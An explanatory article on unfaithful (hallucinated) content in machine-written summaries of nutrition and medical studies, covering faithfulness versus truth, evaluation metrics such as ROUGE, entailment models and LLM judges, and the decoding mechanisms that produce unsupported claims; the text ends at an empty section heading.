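# Unfaithful content in machine summaries of health studies, and designs that extract source text first

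## Summaries of health studies and what makes them unfaithful

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to condense one or more texts into a shorter one. In health research, it usually condenses the findings of several studies into a few sentences for people who will not read the studies. When a program generates new wording, the summary sometimes includes claims about a food, drug or patient that appear nowhere in the sources. Researchers call such a summary unfaithful. One type of remedy makes the program select passages from the sources before it writes.

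### Who summarises studies, and what they start from

PubMed, the most widely used index of medical papers, holds more than 32 million articles, according to *A Survey on Medical Document Summarization* (Jain, Jangra and colleagues, 2022). No doctor can keep up with that many, so people summarise them. Cochrane, an international network of researchers, publishes long reviews that bring together the trials of a treatment, chiefly for clinicians and the bodies that write medical guidelines. Hospital doctors also write summaries, though often of a patient's records, such as a discharge summary that condenses the notes and test results from a whole stay. Websites such as Healthline summarise studies for the general public. *Nutri-bullets* (Shah, Yu and colleagues, 2021) shows that each section of a typical Healthline page on a food has a short paragraph citing studies, followed by a box that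 gives the main point in a sentence or two.

The studies behind such a box vary in what they can establish. In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets the treatment and when, so any clear difference in the results probably comes from the treatment. *Benefits of Short-Term (4-Week) Daily Walnut Consumption in Middle-Aged Adults* is a modest example. Its participants, all at risk of metabolic syndrome (a cluster of warning signs for heart disease and diabetes), ate walnuts every day for four weeks, and the researchers compared the results with those from a period without walnuts.

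A systematic review gathers studies by rules fixed in advance, and a meta-analysis pools their numbers. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2013), in *Flavonoid intake and risk of CVD*, did both for flavonoids, a large group of compounds in fruit, vegetables, tea and red wine. They found 2,789 publications, very few of which met their criteria, and their final analysis used fourteen cohort studies. In these studies, researchers recorded what people chose to eat and then followed them for 5.6 to 28 years. People who ate the most flavonols, one class of flavonoid, had 0.89 times the risk of cardiovascular disease of people who ate the least.

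In the research on food summaries, the program receives only each paper's abstract, the opening summary of its question, method, results and conclusion. The 7,750 abstracts that Shah and colleagues collected average 327 words. Abstracts leave out some of what the papers report. For example, Wang and colleagues scored the quality of their fourteen studies from 0 to 6, and none scored a 6. Their abstract omits this finding, so a program that works only from abstracts cannot include it.

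### Copying and rewriting

Shah and colleagues gave several programs the four abstracts behind one Healthline summary about bananas. *High Content of Dopamine, a Strong Antioxidant, in Cavendish Banana* (2000) reports the laboratory finding that dopamine in a common commercial banana is a more potent antioxidant than several food additives and plant compounds. (Antioxidants neutralise free radicals, reactive molecules that can damage cells.) The second source is the flavonoid review by Wang and colleagues. The third, by Obrenovich, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Antioxidants in Health, Disease and Aging*, is a general review whose abstract mentions no particular food. The last covers the chemistry and traditional uses of banana pulp and peel.

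An extractive summary consists only of passages copied from the sources. In the banana example, it might copy the line in which Obrenovich and colleagues write that antioxidants may help lower the incidence of certain cancers and of heart disease. Every word would come from a source, but the reader would learn nothing about bananas. An abstractive summary uses new words. Healthline's human writer wrote one, saying that bananas contain several antioxidants, which may limit the damage from free radicals and reduce the risk of some diseases. Two abstracts supply the first half of that statement, and the other two supply most of the second. No single abstract contains the whole statement, and people want abstractive summaries of several studies because they can combine findings in this way.

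One of the programs, a Transformer trained to write abstractive summaries, produced a sentence on an entirely different subject. It wrote that walnuts contain antioxidants that "may help lower blood pressure" in people with type 2 diabetes.

### How such a model reads and writes

The program was a sequence-to-sequence model, a neural network that takes in one text and produces another. Developers commonly join several documents into one long input. The network splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then adjusts each list based on the others, so "dopamine" gets different numbers near "banana" than near "Parkinson's disease".

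In a Transformer, the network design behind most text generators since the late 2010s, this adjustment uses a table with one weight for every pair of tokens, so the table grows with the square of the text's length. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome Them* (Afzal, Vladika and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers typically limited this growth by cutting the input to its first 512 tokens. Four abstracts of average length come to about 1,300 words, so a model with that limit would not receive the last two.

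The program generates the summary one token at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one and adds it to the summary. It stops when it picks an end marker. The vocabulary is the same whatever the sources contain, so a summary about bananas can include the word "walnuts" even if no source mentions them.

Training sets the probabilities, usually in two rounds. In the first, the network learns general patterns of language from a very large body of text. In the second, it learns the task from training pairs, each made up of a set of source documents and a reference summary, the human-written text that the model should imitate. The reference summaries came from Healthline, and summaries of this type follow a formula of a food, a nutrient, the words "may help" and a disease. EcoWatch's *Why You Should Eat Bananas* (2016) has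 a "bottom line" on antioxidants that matches Healthline's banana sentence almost word for word. The walnut sentence follows the same formula exactly and may well echo a summary of some other food, though Shah and colleagues did not trace its origin.

Today's large language models (LLMs) are closely related to these systems. Most are Transformers, and most still produce text one token at a time from a full vocabulary. However, they have learned from far more text and can summarise abstracts on instruction alone, without any training pairs for the task. Many also accept inputs hundreds of times longer than 512 tokens. Short inputs and scarce training summaries, which limited the models of 2020 and 2021, therefore matter much less for LLMs, but LLMs can still write words that no source contains.

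Old error rates require caution for the same reason. Afzal and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis in which a quarter of the summaries from three leading systems contained material that the source did not support. Those systems are several generations old, so the figure does not indicate how often a current LLM errs.

### Faithful, and true

A summary is faithful if the source documents support what it states, and true if what it states matches the world. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* and warn that researchers do not always observe it. Some use "factual" to mean agreement with the world, while others use it to mean agreement with the source.

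The walnut sentence is an unsupported claim, one that the sources neither make nor imply. Ji and colleagues call this an extrinsic hallucination. None of the four abstracts mentions walnuts, blood pressure or type 2 diabetes, and nothing in them implies a link between the three.

Finding out whether the sentence is true takes much longer. *Nuts and Cardio-Metabolic Disease*, a review of meta-analyses, reports that in 2018 Guasch-Ferré and colleagues pooled eight studies with 402 participants and found no significant effect of walnut-rich diets on blood pressure. The four-week walnut trial found no significant change either. But *Beyond Fish Oil Supplementation* describes a two-year trial in 236 older people. Walnuts lowered systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) by 8.5 mmHg in those who started above 125 mmHg. Musazadeh, Mahmoudinezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Does Walnut Supplementation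 Have Favourable Effect Apolipoprotein A, B and Blood Pressure?*, still call the trial results inconclusive.

The nearest evidence for people with type 2 diabetes is discouraging. A 2015 meta-analysis of 21 trials of all kinds of nuts found no significant change in systolic pressure overall, but a small drop in participants *without* the disease.

So the claim is doubtful, and the word "may" makes it hard to refute. If a large trial confirmed it tomorrow, the sentence would be true but just as unfaithful, because the four abstracts would not have changed.

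Some unsupported claims are true. A medium banana contains 422 mg of potassium, according to the Linus Pauling Institute's *Potassium* (2026). If a summary of the four abstracts included this figure, the claim would be correct and perhaps useful, but still unsupported, since none of the abstracts mentions potassium. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that such additions can make a text more informative, but most researchers treat them with caution. That caution seems right for health summaries, because a reader who sees the potassium figure and the walnut claim above the same four citations cannot tell which one to trust.

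A summary can also faithfully repeat a conclusion that the study's evidence does not establish. Wang and colleagues conclude in their abstract that flavonoids "significantly decrease the risk" of cardiovascular disease, and a summary that repeated this would be faithful. But their evidence comes from cohort studies, which cannot settle whether flavonoids themselves cause the lower risk. People who eat a lot of fruit and vegetables tend to differ from other people in many ways that statistical adjustment can only partly account for.

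A contradicted claim, or intrinsic hallucination, conflicts with the source. For example, a banana summary would contradict its source if it said that people who eat the most flavonols have a *higher* risk of cardiovascular disease. The same Transformer made a similar error when given abstracts about dark chocolate, writing that chocolate can raise the risk of heart disease and diabetes. Human judges gave that sentence the lowest possible mark for faithfulness. Another system, which built its sentence largely from passages of those abstracts, wrote that dark chocolate lowers blood pressure and insulin resistance in healthy people.

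Omission is the loss of important source content, and it can occur even when every sentence in a summary is faithful. Obrenovich and colleagues caution that some antioxidants "potentially could do more harm than good" and that it is too early to define their clinical benefit. Healthline's banana summary includes neither caveat. A summary that reduces 1,300 words to about 20 must drop nearly everything, so deciding which gaps count as omissions requires judging what readers need. Someone deciding whether to take antioxidant pills surely needs a warning of possible harm.

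Faithfulness is hardest to judge when a summary states something its sources only imply. None of the four abstracts says that eating bananas lowers the risk of disease. Healthline's writer inferred this from the claims that bananas contain antioxidants and that antioxidants may protect against disease. Most readers would accept that inference, but a strict reader might object that the banana study measured dopamine, which is not a flavonoid, while the evidence on heart disease concerns only flavonoids. Judges who disagree about which inferences to accept will score the same summary differently, which makes faithfulness difficult to measure.

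### Selecting before writing

An extractive summary of the banana abstracts could not contain the walnut sentence, because the abstracts have no such sentence to copy. Extract-first designs try to keep some of that safety while producing readable prose about the right food. The system first selects source text, often as spans (continuous stretches of a few words to a sentence), and then writes the summary from that text.

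Designs differ in how much freedom they give the model in the second step. With free generation, the model works from the selected text but can still choose any word at every step, including "walnuts" when the text is about bananas. With constrained fusion, the selected spans stay fixed and the model only fills the gaps between them. Shah and colleagues built their system, Nutri-bullets, in both forms, and both produced sentences about bananas from the banana abstracts.

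That result fits two explanations. A short input without irrelevant material may be enough to keep a model on its subject, in which case any good selector would help, whatever writes the final text. Or the protection may come from leaving the model little to write, in which case a developer who pairs a careful selector with a free-writing LLM would lose most of that protection. Does extracting source text first reduce fabrication at all, and if so, is the selection step or the writing step responsible?

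## How faithfulness is measured, and how far the measures can be trusted

Researchers have not agreed on how to count unsupported claims. Some measures compare a generated summary with its source documents, as a test of faithfulness should. Others compare it with a reference summary written by a human expert, which tests whether the two say the same thing. Papers often call both kinds of measure "factuality", but a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

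### Word overlap

ROUGE, long the standard measure in summarisation research, measures the overlap between a generated summary and a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. It then calculates the proportion of each text that the series makes up and combines the two proportions into a score between 0 and 1.

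Healthline's banana summary has 21 words and the walnut sentence has 15. Their longest common subsequence is four words, "antioxidants may help lower", so the walnut sentence has a ROUGE-L score of 0.22. But if a program copied Healthline's summary and changed one word, so that bananas "raise" the risk of disease, its sentence would score 0.95 despite contradicting the sources.

Meteor also compares the summary with the reference, but it accepts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches. It would rate the altered sentence nearly as high. Neither measure uses the source documents, so a summary can score lower for correctly reporting a finding that the human writer left out.

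Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, checked ROUGE-L against medical judgement. They trained five versions of a summariser on Cochrane reviews, with the trial abstracts as input and the reviewers' conclusions as the reference. A doctor they hired rated the factuality of 500 summaries from 1 to 5. Summaries with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to get higher ratings, but the trend was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.18). The doctor was judging agreement with the reviewers' conclusions, so the ratings do not show whether a summary was faithful to the trial abstracts.

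A later study found an even weaker link between automated scores and human judgements. *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) examined six systems that summarise the trials behind Cochrane reviews. Two annotators checked 597 summaries against the reference summaries for the patients, treatment and outcome, the direction of the effect, and the strength of the claim. ROUGE's correlations with these checks all lay between −0.04 and 0.01.

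Five raters also compared summaries in pairs and chose the one closer to the reference. One of the six systems, SciSpace, used an extract-first design with free generation. It came first on four of the seven automatic measures but last in the raters' combined ranking. Six systems are too few for firm conclusions, and the ranking shifted somewhat when the researchers resampled the raters' choices. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge extract-first designs by automatic scores alone.

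The most promising measure in that study counted how many of the reference's patient groups, treatments and outcomes also appeared in the generated summary. It correlated at 0.36 with the annotators' judgement of the same elements. SciSpace ranked last both on this measure and with the raters.

### Relation scores

Shah and colleagues compared relations instead of words. One program tags the foods, nutrients and health conditions in a text. Another labels how they relate: a food contains a nutrient, for example, or a nutrient decreases a condition. "Bananas contain antioxidants" becomes the triple (bananas, antioxidants, contain). Shah and colleagues then compute two percentages, where KG stands for "knowledge graph":

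KG(I), the input-relation score = relations in the summary that also occur in the input abstracts ÷ all relations in the summary

KG(G), the reference-relation score = relations in the reference that also occur in the summary ÷ all relations in the reference

Suppose a summary claims that bananas contain antioxidants, which the abstracts support, and that bananas lower blood pressure, which they do not. Its KG(I) is 50%. If the reference has three relations and the summary includes only the one about antioxidants, its KG(G) is 33%. (One paragraph of *Nutri-bullets* swaps the two labels when it discusses the results, but the results table follows these definitions.)

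KG(I) therefore measures faithfulness and KG(G) measures relevance. But KG(I) covers only a few types of relation. The triples do not record the dose, the number of participants, the type of study or the word "may", so "bananas may lower the risk" and "bananas lower the risk" produce the same triple. A summary containing a single relation scores 100% on KG(I) if the source supports that relation, however much the summary omits.

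The matching is also loose, because two entities count as the same if the lists of numbers that represent them have a cosine similarity above 0.7. This lets "heart disease" match "cardiovascular disease", but it could also match two related conditions that a doctor would keep apart. Any mistake by the tagging programs also affects the score.

### Findings-JSD

Wallace and colleagues designed a measure for one question that matters to clinicians: does the summary report that the treatment made a difference? One program picks out the sentence with the main finding. Another estimates the probability that this sentence reports a significant difference and the probability that it reports none. The researchers run both programs on the reference and on the generated summary, which gives two pairs of probabilities, P and Q. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) expresses how far apart they are:

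JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(i) log₂[P(i) / M(i)] + ½ Σ Q(i) log₂[Q(i) / M(i)], where M = ½(P + Q)

Each sum runs over the two possible findings. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 when the pairs are identical and 1 when they are completely opposed.

Suppose the program gives the reference a 0.9 probability of reporting a difference and a 0.1 probability of reporting none. It gives the generated summary 0.1 and 0.9. M, the average of the two, is then 0.5 and 0.5. Each sum is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or 0.53, so the divergence is 0.53. If the program gave the generated summary 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the divergence would be only 0.01.

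Unlike ROUGE-L, findings-JSD predicted the doctor's ratings, which were lower when the divergence was larger (p < 0.01). But the relationship was weak, accounting for 5% of the variation in the ratings (R² = 0.05), and the measure could not distinguish between two versions of the summariser whose ratings from the doctor clearly differed.

Part of the reason may be that Wallace and colleagues merged "significant increase" and "significant decrease" into one category. If a drug reduces deaths according to the reference but increases them according to the summary, both count as a significant difference, and the divergence is close to zero. The measure would therefore not detect one of the most dangerous errors a medical summary can contain.

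### Human ratings

Researchers usually test automatic measures against human ratings. For *Nutri-bullets*, three people scored each summary from 1 to 4 for faithfulness to the abstracts, and Shah and colleagues averaged the scores. Such averages are more trustworthy when the raters agree closely. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, such as scores of 3 and 4.

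In the pilot by Wallace and colleagues, one of the authors, a doctor, and three candidate raters scored the same 50 summaries. The team rejected two candidates for giving everything high scores, including summaries that blatantly disagreed with the reference. It hired the third, who reached a weighted kappa of 0.535 with the author on factuality. On a later random sample of 50 summaries, their kappa was 0.04, and the author's scores were 1.62 points higher on average. The pilot figure probably overstated their agreement, because the team had chosen this rater for agreeing with the author on those summaries.

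Most of the disagreements between the two raters were understandable. For example, a reference might note a lack of reliable evidence but suggest a possible small benefit, while the generated summary mentioned only the lack of evidence. One rater could count that as agreement and the other as an error. Both raters still ranked the five versions in broadly the same order, so their ratings are more useful for comparing the versions' accuracy than for judging how accurate each one was.

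Raters in other studies answered different questions. In *FactPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) had two senior medical students check LLM summaries of trial abstracts element by element. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025) asked four medical experts which of two summaries was better, with ties allowed. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026) asked 31 clinicians 94 yes-or-no questions about each of 30 summaries. These studies did not all calculate kappa in the same way, so small differences between the figures mean little.

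| Study | What the raters judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Agreement with the reference's conclusions, pilot | 0.54 |
| Wallace and colleagues | The same, later sample | 0.04 |
| Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues | Direction of the effect in the generated summary | 0.78 |
| Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues | Match with the reference on outcomes | 0.24 |
| Joseph and colleagues | Accuracy about the treatment | 0.80 |
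| Joseph and colleagues | Accuracy about the results | 0.47 |
| Deschepper and colleagues | Layout and content, yes or no | 0.36 (median) |
| Chen and colleagues | Which of two summaries is better | 0.04 to 0.24 |

Raters agree most when the question is narrow and has a definite answer, such as which treatment a trial tested. The four experts in the study by Chen and colleagues were unanimous on only 19% of the 246 pairs when asked for an overall preference.

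The same raters can look far more consistent when agreement is measured with a different statistic. Deschepper and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.945, which suggests almost perfect agreement. The ICC reflects how much of the variation in answers comes from the items and how much from the raters. Nearly everyone answered yes to most of the layout questions, and such lopsided answers raise the ICC and lower kappa. Agreement was weakest on medication, the section with the most hallucinations.

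### Entailment models

An entailment model estimates the probability that a passage from the source supports a sentence from the summary. Developers train it on many labelled pairs. Because it needs no reference summary, it looks well suited to measuring faithfulness.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested an entailment model and three related checkers by adding empty phrases to summaries. In one case, adding a sentence asserting that the summary matched the document raised the score of a claim about a games console's release date from 0.33 to 0.76. On average, such additions raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error did. Appending a random sentence from the source to a faulty summary often had a similar effect, without removing the error.

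This makes small gains hard to interpret. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) used an entailment model to score LLM summaries of clinical trials and found that giving the LLMs retrieved medical knowledge raised the faithfulness score by 0.013. The gain was statistically significant, but about a tenth of what an empty phrase added in the other study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, but a gain this small is still weak evidence that the summaries contained fewer errors.

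Joseph and colleagues found that four existing automatic measures could identify which LLM was more accurate overall but were poor at identifying which individual summaries were more accurate. The measures' rank correlations with the experts' average ratings of single summaries ranged from 0.15 to 0.29, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4's own ratings.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the source, the summary and written instructions, and returns a score or a verdict on each claim. At its best, it agrees with clinicians about as well as they agree with one another. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, a judge that scored summaries of patient records reached an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.818 with human experts, and took 22 seconds per evaluation compared with the experts' 600. *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization*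 (2025) reports a weaker correlation of 0.55 between GPT-4 and human ratings of factuality on summaries of several medical papers, the task closest to the banana example.

Empty phrases hardly affected the LLM judge that Ramprasad and Wallace tested, but it sometimes preferred a true summary to one that matched the source. They gave it Wikipedia articles altered to include false statements, along with summaries that either matched the altered article or stated the real fact. A judge of faithfulness should prefer the summary that matches the article. The LLM preferred the true but unsupported summary in about 3% of cases, and made the equivalent mistake with unaltered articles in 0.2%. The effect is small, but it matters for health summaries because a judge may accept a correct figure for the potassium in a banana even when the source doesn't support it.

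LLM judges also raise false alarms. In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), little more than half of the hallucinations a judge reported in clinical notes were real. Most of the rest were ordinary clinical rewording. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of 606 automatic warnings about answers to cardiology questions, in which 284 were confirmed as hallucinations and 235 were attributed to the checker's errors.

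High agreement with experts can also overstate how reliable an automated judge is. Chen and colleagues report that their GPT-4 judge agreed with at least one of the four experts 83% of the time. But the experts disagreed so often that a judge choosing at random among the three possible answers would have matched at least one of them in roughly 60 to 76% of cases. GPT-4 agreed with the majority verdict only about 51% of the time, and in about a quarter of cases its verdict depended on which summary came first.

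In the same study, the system was 93% accurate at detecting false statements in 100 summaries of patients' questions. But only ten of those summaries contained a false statement, and judging by the published figures, the system missed seven of the ten.

### What counts as an error

A measured hallucination rate also depends on the rule for calling something a hallucination. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), from the documentation-software company Augnito, compares two such rules on clinical notes that an LLM wrote from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. When a judge was instructed to flag every claim that nobody had explicitly stated in the conversation, the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. When the judge was instructed to accept paraphrases, equivalent drug names and inferences that a trained clinician would reasonably draw, the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that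 human annotators found.

In one conversation, a patient who had taken ibuprofen daily for six months described burning stomach pain after meals. The doctor never mentioned a peptic ulcer, but the note summarizing the conversation listed one as the diagnosis. A strict judge counted this as a hallucination, though many doctors would consider a note without a working diagnosis incomplete.

The study does not show that 9% is the correct figure. The second judge could also consult a medical knowledge base and check each claim against every part of the conversation, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the new rule on inference. The judge and the annotators may also have flagged different claims, even though their averages were similar. Some inferences are also unjustified. The same patient mentioned smoking "for about fifteen years", which became a "15 pack-year history" in the note.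 A pack-year means a pack a day for a year, and the patient never said how much they smoked.

Hallucination rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies treat inference the same way. Even Healthline's own banana summary would fail a strict rule that allows no inference, because it relies on one.

### Why copying scores well

If a program copies a sentence from an abstract, an entailment model will almost certainly classify it as supported by the abstract, and KG(I) will be at or near 100%. That result is reasonable on its own, but such scores can mislead researchers who compare a system that copies with one that writes freely, because a high score may reflect the copying rather than an absence of errors.

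Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, tested two entailment-based measures on news summaries. The scores correlated at 0.59 and 0.76 with the average length of the copied passages, but only at 0.36 and 0.38 with human ratings of faithfulness. Both measures identified the more faithful system in about 80% of all pairs, as did the length of the copied passages alone. Among systems that were faithful and copied little, the measures were right about 38% of the time, which is worse than chance.

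Copying does make summaries more faithful, so the scores are not entirely wrong. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) trained the same model on four sets of news headlines that differed in how much wording they copied from their articles. The model that copied least took 50% of its words from the source, and human judges called its output faithful 72% of the time. The model that copied most took 87% of its words from the source, and judges called its output faithful 89% of the time. Joseph and colleagues also found that medical experts gave the best accuracy ratings to the LLM that stayed closest to the wording of the trial abstracts, but its summaries were the hardest to read.

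Another reason KG(I) favours extract-first designs is that Shah and colleagues used the same tagging programs to find relations in the abstracts for their system and to score the finished summaries. If the programs tag a passage wrongly, the system may extract that passage, and the scorer may then repeat the error in the summary and count a match, which would raise the system's score.

A fairer test compares systems that copy the same amount of source text. Ladhak and colleagues used their four models as a baseline to show how faithful an ordinary summariser becomes just by copying more. Recently published methods for improving faithfulness did not consistently beat this baseline, and most of their apparent gains came from extra copying. Shah and colleagues made no such comparison, so the scores their human raters gave after reading the abstracts are stronger evidence for their system than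 its KG(I).

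## How word-by-word generation produces unsupported claims

A model's normal training and the way it picks each token are enough to produce a sentence like the walnut one, even when the source is short and clear.

### What training rewards

Call the source documents in a training pair x, and the tokens of its reference summary y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T. Developers adjust the network to make this sum as large as possible across all the pairs:

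Σ log p(y_t | y₁, …, y_(t−1), x), for t = 1 to T

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the next reference token, given the sources and the preceding reference tokens. In *Get To The Point*, See, Liu and Manning (2017) trained a news summariser this way on 287,226 article-summary pairs.

If the network gives the word "antioxidants" in Healthline's sentence about bananas a probability of 0.5, the word adds log 0.5, or −0.69, to the sum. At a probability of 0.05, it adds −3.0. Training increases the sum, so it raises the probability of whatever word the human writer used at that point.

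The sum has no separate term for whether the abstracts support a word. The abstracts would support "dopamine" in that position but not "potassium", yet training treats the two words alike because the reference uses neither. The sum also gives no more weight to the name of the food than to the word "the".

Training teaches the network to use the abstracts where they help predict the reference summary. Without them, it would be hard to guess that a summary is about bananas. But the network can predict the words "may help lower" well while making little use of the abstracts, because those words are part of the formula that such summaries follow.

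*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the training objectives would lead models to generate errors even if the training texts contained none. Reference summaries that contain claims not found in their sources lead to more errors.

### One step of decoding

Suppose a model has written "Bananas contain antioxidants, which may help lower" and the program must pick the next token. The two columns of this table show invented probabilities for a model that receives only the topic (bananas, antioxidants, disease) and for one that also receives the four abstracts.

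| Next token | Topic only | Topic and abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| blood | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| heart | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| cancer | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| all others | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The abstracts make "heart" and "cancer", which fit what Obrenovich and colleagues wrote, three times as likely, and "blood" less likely. But "blood pressure" is so common in writing about food and health that "blood" is still the most likely single token, even though "heart" and "cancer" have a higher combined probability, 0.45. A program that always picks the most likely token will write "blood", then almost certainly "pressure", although none of the abstracts mentions blood pressure.

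Many programs instead pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at a temperature of 0 the program always takes the most likely token. In this example, a temperature of 0 would guarantee the error, while proportional sampling would produce it 40% of the time.

See and colleagues found that their basic summarisation model often made this kind of error, replacing an uncommon word with a more common one. In one article, Nigeria's newly elected president expected to "thwart criminals", but the model wrote that his administration would "destabilize nigeria's economy".

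Programs can also use beam search, which keeps several partial summaries and ranks each by the product of its tokens' probabilities before choosing one. This does not help when every likely summary contains the same mistake. Sridhar and Visser (2022), in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of a BBC story about a car accident that involved the tennis player Venus Williams and led to the death of a 78-year-old man. All five of the model's top candidates contained the false claim that Williams had died.

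Sridhar and Visser then added an entailment model's score to the ranking, and none of the new top five contained the error. But across 50 news articles, the average human rating for faithfulness rose only from 3.37 to 3.48 out of 5.

### How one wrong word leads to others

Once the program picks "blood", that word becomes part of the input for every later step. Phrases that often accompany "blood pressure", such as "in people with type 2 diabetes", become more likely. The walnut sentence contains this sequence and may have developed this way.

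Training gives a model little practice in recovering from such a mistake. During training, See and colleagues' network always received the previous word of the reference summary, even when it would have chosen a different one. When generating summaries after training, it received the word it had just produced, whether or not that word was correct.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed that an early error can lead a model to make further false claims. In one test, the prompt listed twelve flights and asked whether any series of them connected two cities. The correct answer was always no. GPT-4 nearly always began its answer with "Yes" or "No", and after a wrong "Yes" it described a route that included flights missing from the list. In a separate conversation, it usually identified these flights as nonexistent. Across this and two other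 tests, it identified 87% of its own false claims as false.

The list was in the prompt, so these errors were failures of faithfulness to a source, not gaps in knowledge. But GPT-4 is now several generations old, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose questions that a model cannot answer reliably in a single step. The test demonstrates the mechanism but does not estimate how often it occurs in summaries.

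In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured snowballing in long answers that models wrote without a source. In the smallest of a family of open models, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to fail a fact check if the previous claim had failed. In a model about thirteen times larger, it was 1.71 times as likely. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable.

In the same data, the larger model made errors less often than the smallest one after both correct and wrong claims, although a first error raised its error rate more. After a correct claim, the next one was wrong 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% of the time in the larger one. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives error rates after a wrong claim of about 80% and 50%. Some topics are also harder than others, which would make errors cluster even without snowballing. Chakrabarti tried to control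 for this by using only answers that contained both right and wrong claims.

Errors have less room to snowball in a 20-word summary than in a long answer, but the summary's first few words usually name the food, and the rest depends on that choice.

### Permission to copy

One response is to let the model copy words directly from the source. See and colleagues built a pointer-generator network, which combines two sets of probabilities at each step. One covers the ordinary vocabulary. The other covers the words of the source and comes from attention, a set of weights that shows how much the network is drawing on each source word at that moment. The probability of a word w is then:

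P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × A(w)

A(w) is the total attention on all occurrences of w in the source. The network calculates p_gen at each step, and its value ranges from 0 (only copying) to 1 (only generating).

Suppose that in the banana example "heart" receives 0.35 of the attention. "Blood" receives none because it does not occur in the abstracts. If p_gen is 0.5, "heart" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.35, or about 0.33, and "blood" has 0.5 × 0.40, or 0.20, so the program writes the supported word, "heart". If p_gen is 0.9, "heart" drops to about 0.31 and "blood" rises to 0.36, so the program writes "blood" again.

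The network learns p_gen, the probability of generating a word rather than copying one, from the same objective as the rest of the model. It copies when copying helps to reproduce the reference summary. Human writers often use their own words, and average p_gen rose from about 0.30 to 0.53 during training. When the finished model wrote summaries, p_gen averaged only 0.17, and the model copied whole sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human writers. See and colleagues think this happened because the model no longer had the reference to guide it word by word. The heavy copying was a by-product of training, not a design requirement, and different training data could produce less of it.

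Copying removed many errors. The new model correctly reported that the Nigerian president would "thwart criminals". But a model can copy every word and still misstate the source. In the article, the president promised to fight corruption across Nigeria and to curb violence in the northeast. One version of the pointer-generator network wrote that he would fight corruption in the northeast. See and colleagues call that summary accurate, but it links the northeast to corruption instead of violence.

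Most LLMs have no separate p_gen. They copy by giving high probabilities to words from the source, but they are not required to copy. Constrained fusion requires copying, though a model can still connect two fixed spans wrongly, as in the Nigerian example.

### Penalising the usual phrase

If common phrases crowd out the source, a program could penalise words that are likely for the topic in general. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, tested this idea. Mutual information here means how much more likely a word becomes once the model has the full source and not just the topic. Their program scores each possible next token as follows:

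score(y_t) = log p(y_t | x, d, y₁, …, y_(t−1)) − λ × u_t × log q(y_t | d, y₁, …, y_(t−1))

The summariser computes p. A smaller language model computes q from the summary so far and a short prompt d, which contains three keywords from the source. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The switch u_t is 1 when the summariser is uncertain, meaning its probability is spread over many tokens, and 0 otherwise.

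With the invented numbers from the banana example, λ set to 0.5 and the switch on, "blood" scores log 0.40 − 0.5 × log 0.50, or −0.57. "Heart" scores log 0.30 − 0.5 × log 0.10, or −0.05. The program now picks "heart" because the abstracts raised its probability from 0.10 to 0.30.

The gains on 11,333 BBC articles were small, and Chae and colleagues describe them as modest. The rule raised an automatic faithfulness score from 60.02 with ordinary beam search to 60.78, but lowered ROUGE-L from 35.90 to 35.81. An earlier version, which penalised generally common words regardless of topic, had a faithfulness score of 60.09.

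The result only weakly supports the idea that topic habits cause most unsupported claims. Replacing the keywords with random words from the article still produced more than half of the full gain, raising the score to 60.47. The summariser also received the chosen words in its prompt, so some of the benefit may have come simply from repeating parts of the source.

Chae and colleagues also examined 500 summaries and found errors in 232. In 120 of these, the keywords had failed to capture the topic, so the errors do not show how well the penalty works with suitable keywords. In the other 112, the keywords were suitable but the summary was still wrong, often about a number or a name. Penalizing common phrases does not help the program choose between two equally uncommon numbers when only one appears in the source.

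### Lost qualifiers

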